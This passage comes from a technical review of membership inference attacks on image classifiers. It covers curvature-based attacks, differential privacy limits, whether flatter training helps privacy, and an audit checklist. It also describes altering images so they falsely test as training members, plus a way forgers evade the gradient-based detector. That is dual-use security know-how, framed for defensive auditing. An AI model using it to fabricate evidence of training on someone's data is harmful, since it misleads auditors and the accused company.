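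The fit shows little more than that AUROC levels off as privacy weakens. The theorem sets an upper limit on the KL divergence between two score distributions, and AUROC isn't proportional to that divergence. In the equal-variance normal model, a divergence of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a divergence of 2 gives 0.92. The fit also holds constant the spread of the curvature scores and the upper limit on the loss, although Ravikumar and colleagues say that both depend on ε in practice.

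A stronger test would measure the curve's constants separately, use them to predict the AUROC before running the attack, and also run a loss-only attack on the same private models. The published experiment didn't compare the two attacks, so it doesn't show whether curvature keeps any advantage over loss alone under DP-SGD.

Differential privacy itself gives a limit that needs no fitting. For any membership attack,

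TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

and, ignoring δ, the AUROC can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the limits are an AUROC of 0.73 and a detection rate of about 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At ε = 5, they are 0.993 and 15%. Most of the models in the experiment had ε of 5 or more, where the guarantee rules out very little.

DP-SGD can still protect training data in practice at such values of ε. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) examines attacks that compare successive versions of a model. At ε = 8, the noise pushed all the ROC curves towards chance, though the strongest attack kept a small lead at low false positive rates. The formal guarantee at that ε would allow almost perfect detection. So testers can't infer a small ε from a weak attack result, or conclude that a model leaks because its ε is large.

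### Whether flatter training helps privacy

Another possible defence is to penalize input curvature during training. Researchers developed curvature regularization to make models more robust, and Ravikumar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on adversarial examples also lowers input curvature. A curvature attack depends on the difference between members and non-members, so a flatter loss may not weaken it.

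The two-class formula, tr(H) = p(1 − p)‖s‖², shows how the penalty could backfire. Training can reduce curvature on the training images by making the logits less sensitive, which lowers ‖s‖, or by raising confidence. Moving p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the curvature ninefold if ‖s‖ stays the same. If confidence rises only on training images, members become easier to recognise by both curvature and loss. A developer should therefore check the curvature gap between training and held-out images as well as the average curvature.

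Flatness with respect to the weights can also come with weaker privacy. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) studies a training method that seeks weights around which the loss is flat. The resulting models generalized better but leaked more membership information, so better generalization isn't enough to establish better privacy. This result doesn't show that input-curvature penalties have the same effect.

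### Images altered to look like training members

Membership tests usually assume that the image being tested is unaltered. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone changes it first. For example, a person could make an invisible change to a private photograph and then use a membership test to claim that a company had trained on it.

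The method works like an adversarial attack in reverse, following the gradient to raise the model's confidence in the correct label while limiting the change to each pixel value. When altered non-members replaced ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, LiRA's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

Gao and colleagues found that altered images have unusually small input gradients, even compared with true members on which the model is similarly confident. When the model's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, the average gradient length was 0.73 for altered images and 1.09 for members. Their detector flags images with small gradients. Among images that a loss attack had classified as members, it separated altered images from true members with an AUROC of 0.91.

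That version needs the model's weights. With queries alone, the AUROC fell to about 0.82. The query-only detector used 200 queries per image to compare the model's confidence at x + hu and x − hu for 100 random unit vectors u, with h = 0.001. Sampling 100 directions should add an error of only about 7% to the gradient length, so other errors, such as rounding when confidence is close to 1, may explain part of the drop. A larger step might help, but Gao and colleagues report only this setting.

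The curvature attack was not tested on these altered images, but the two-class formula suggests that they would fool it too. At equal confidence, curvature is proportional to the square of the gradient's length. The measured gradients imply that the altered images have about 36% to 45% of the curvature of true members with similar confidence. In a curvature attack, this would probably count as strong evidence of membership. An auditor could instead treat curvature that is too low for the model's confidence as a warning sign. This check would use the detector's 200 queries plus one at the original image.

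A forger who knows about the detector can avoid small gradients, but this makes the forgery less effective. With a strong penalty on small gradients, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.59, and LiRA's recovered to 0.71, almost its original value. These tests used a version of the detector that has access to the weights, so they don't show how well the query-only version resists such a forger.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the membership attack's score by a weight that shrinks when the gradient is small. On a mixture of members, ordinary non-members and altered images, this raised LiRA's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.79. With defences such as DP-SGD in place, ordinary LiRA scored 0.55 to 0.58 and the weighted version scored about 0.65 to 0.69. If possible, an auditor should prevent this kind of manipulation by obtaining the original files from an independent source.

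### A checklist for an audit

- Send the same image repeatedly, then send near-copies. This helps to distinguish noise that changes with every query from noise that is fixed for each file.
- Sweep the step size with the defence switched on. A failure at h = 0.001 shows only that this step failed.
- Give the attacker knowledge of the defence. Put the shadow models behind the same output filter or train them with the same method, and let the attacker average answers or correct for known scaling.
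- Compare the curvature attack with a loss-only attack that has the same query budget and shadow models. The loss-only attack should spend its extra queries on repeats, crops or mirror images. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* cites the theoretical result that the best attack needs only the loss, which makes this comparison essential.
- Report the TPR at a low FPR alongside the AUROC, and include the number of non-members. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows a single false positive. With 10,000, it allows ten, which gives a steadier estimate.
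- Record the cost to honest users, including lost accuracy, distorted confidence scores, added delay and false alarms.
- State which attack each defence was up against. If a defence stopped only adversarial examples, report its effect on curvature-based membership inference as unknown.
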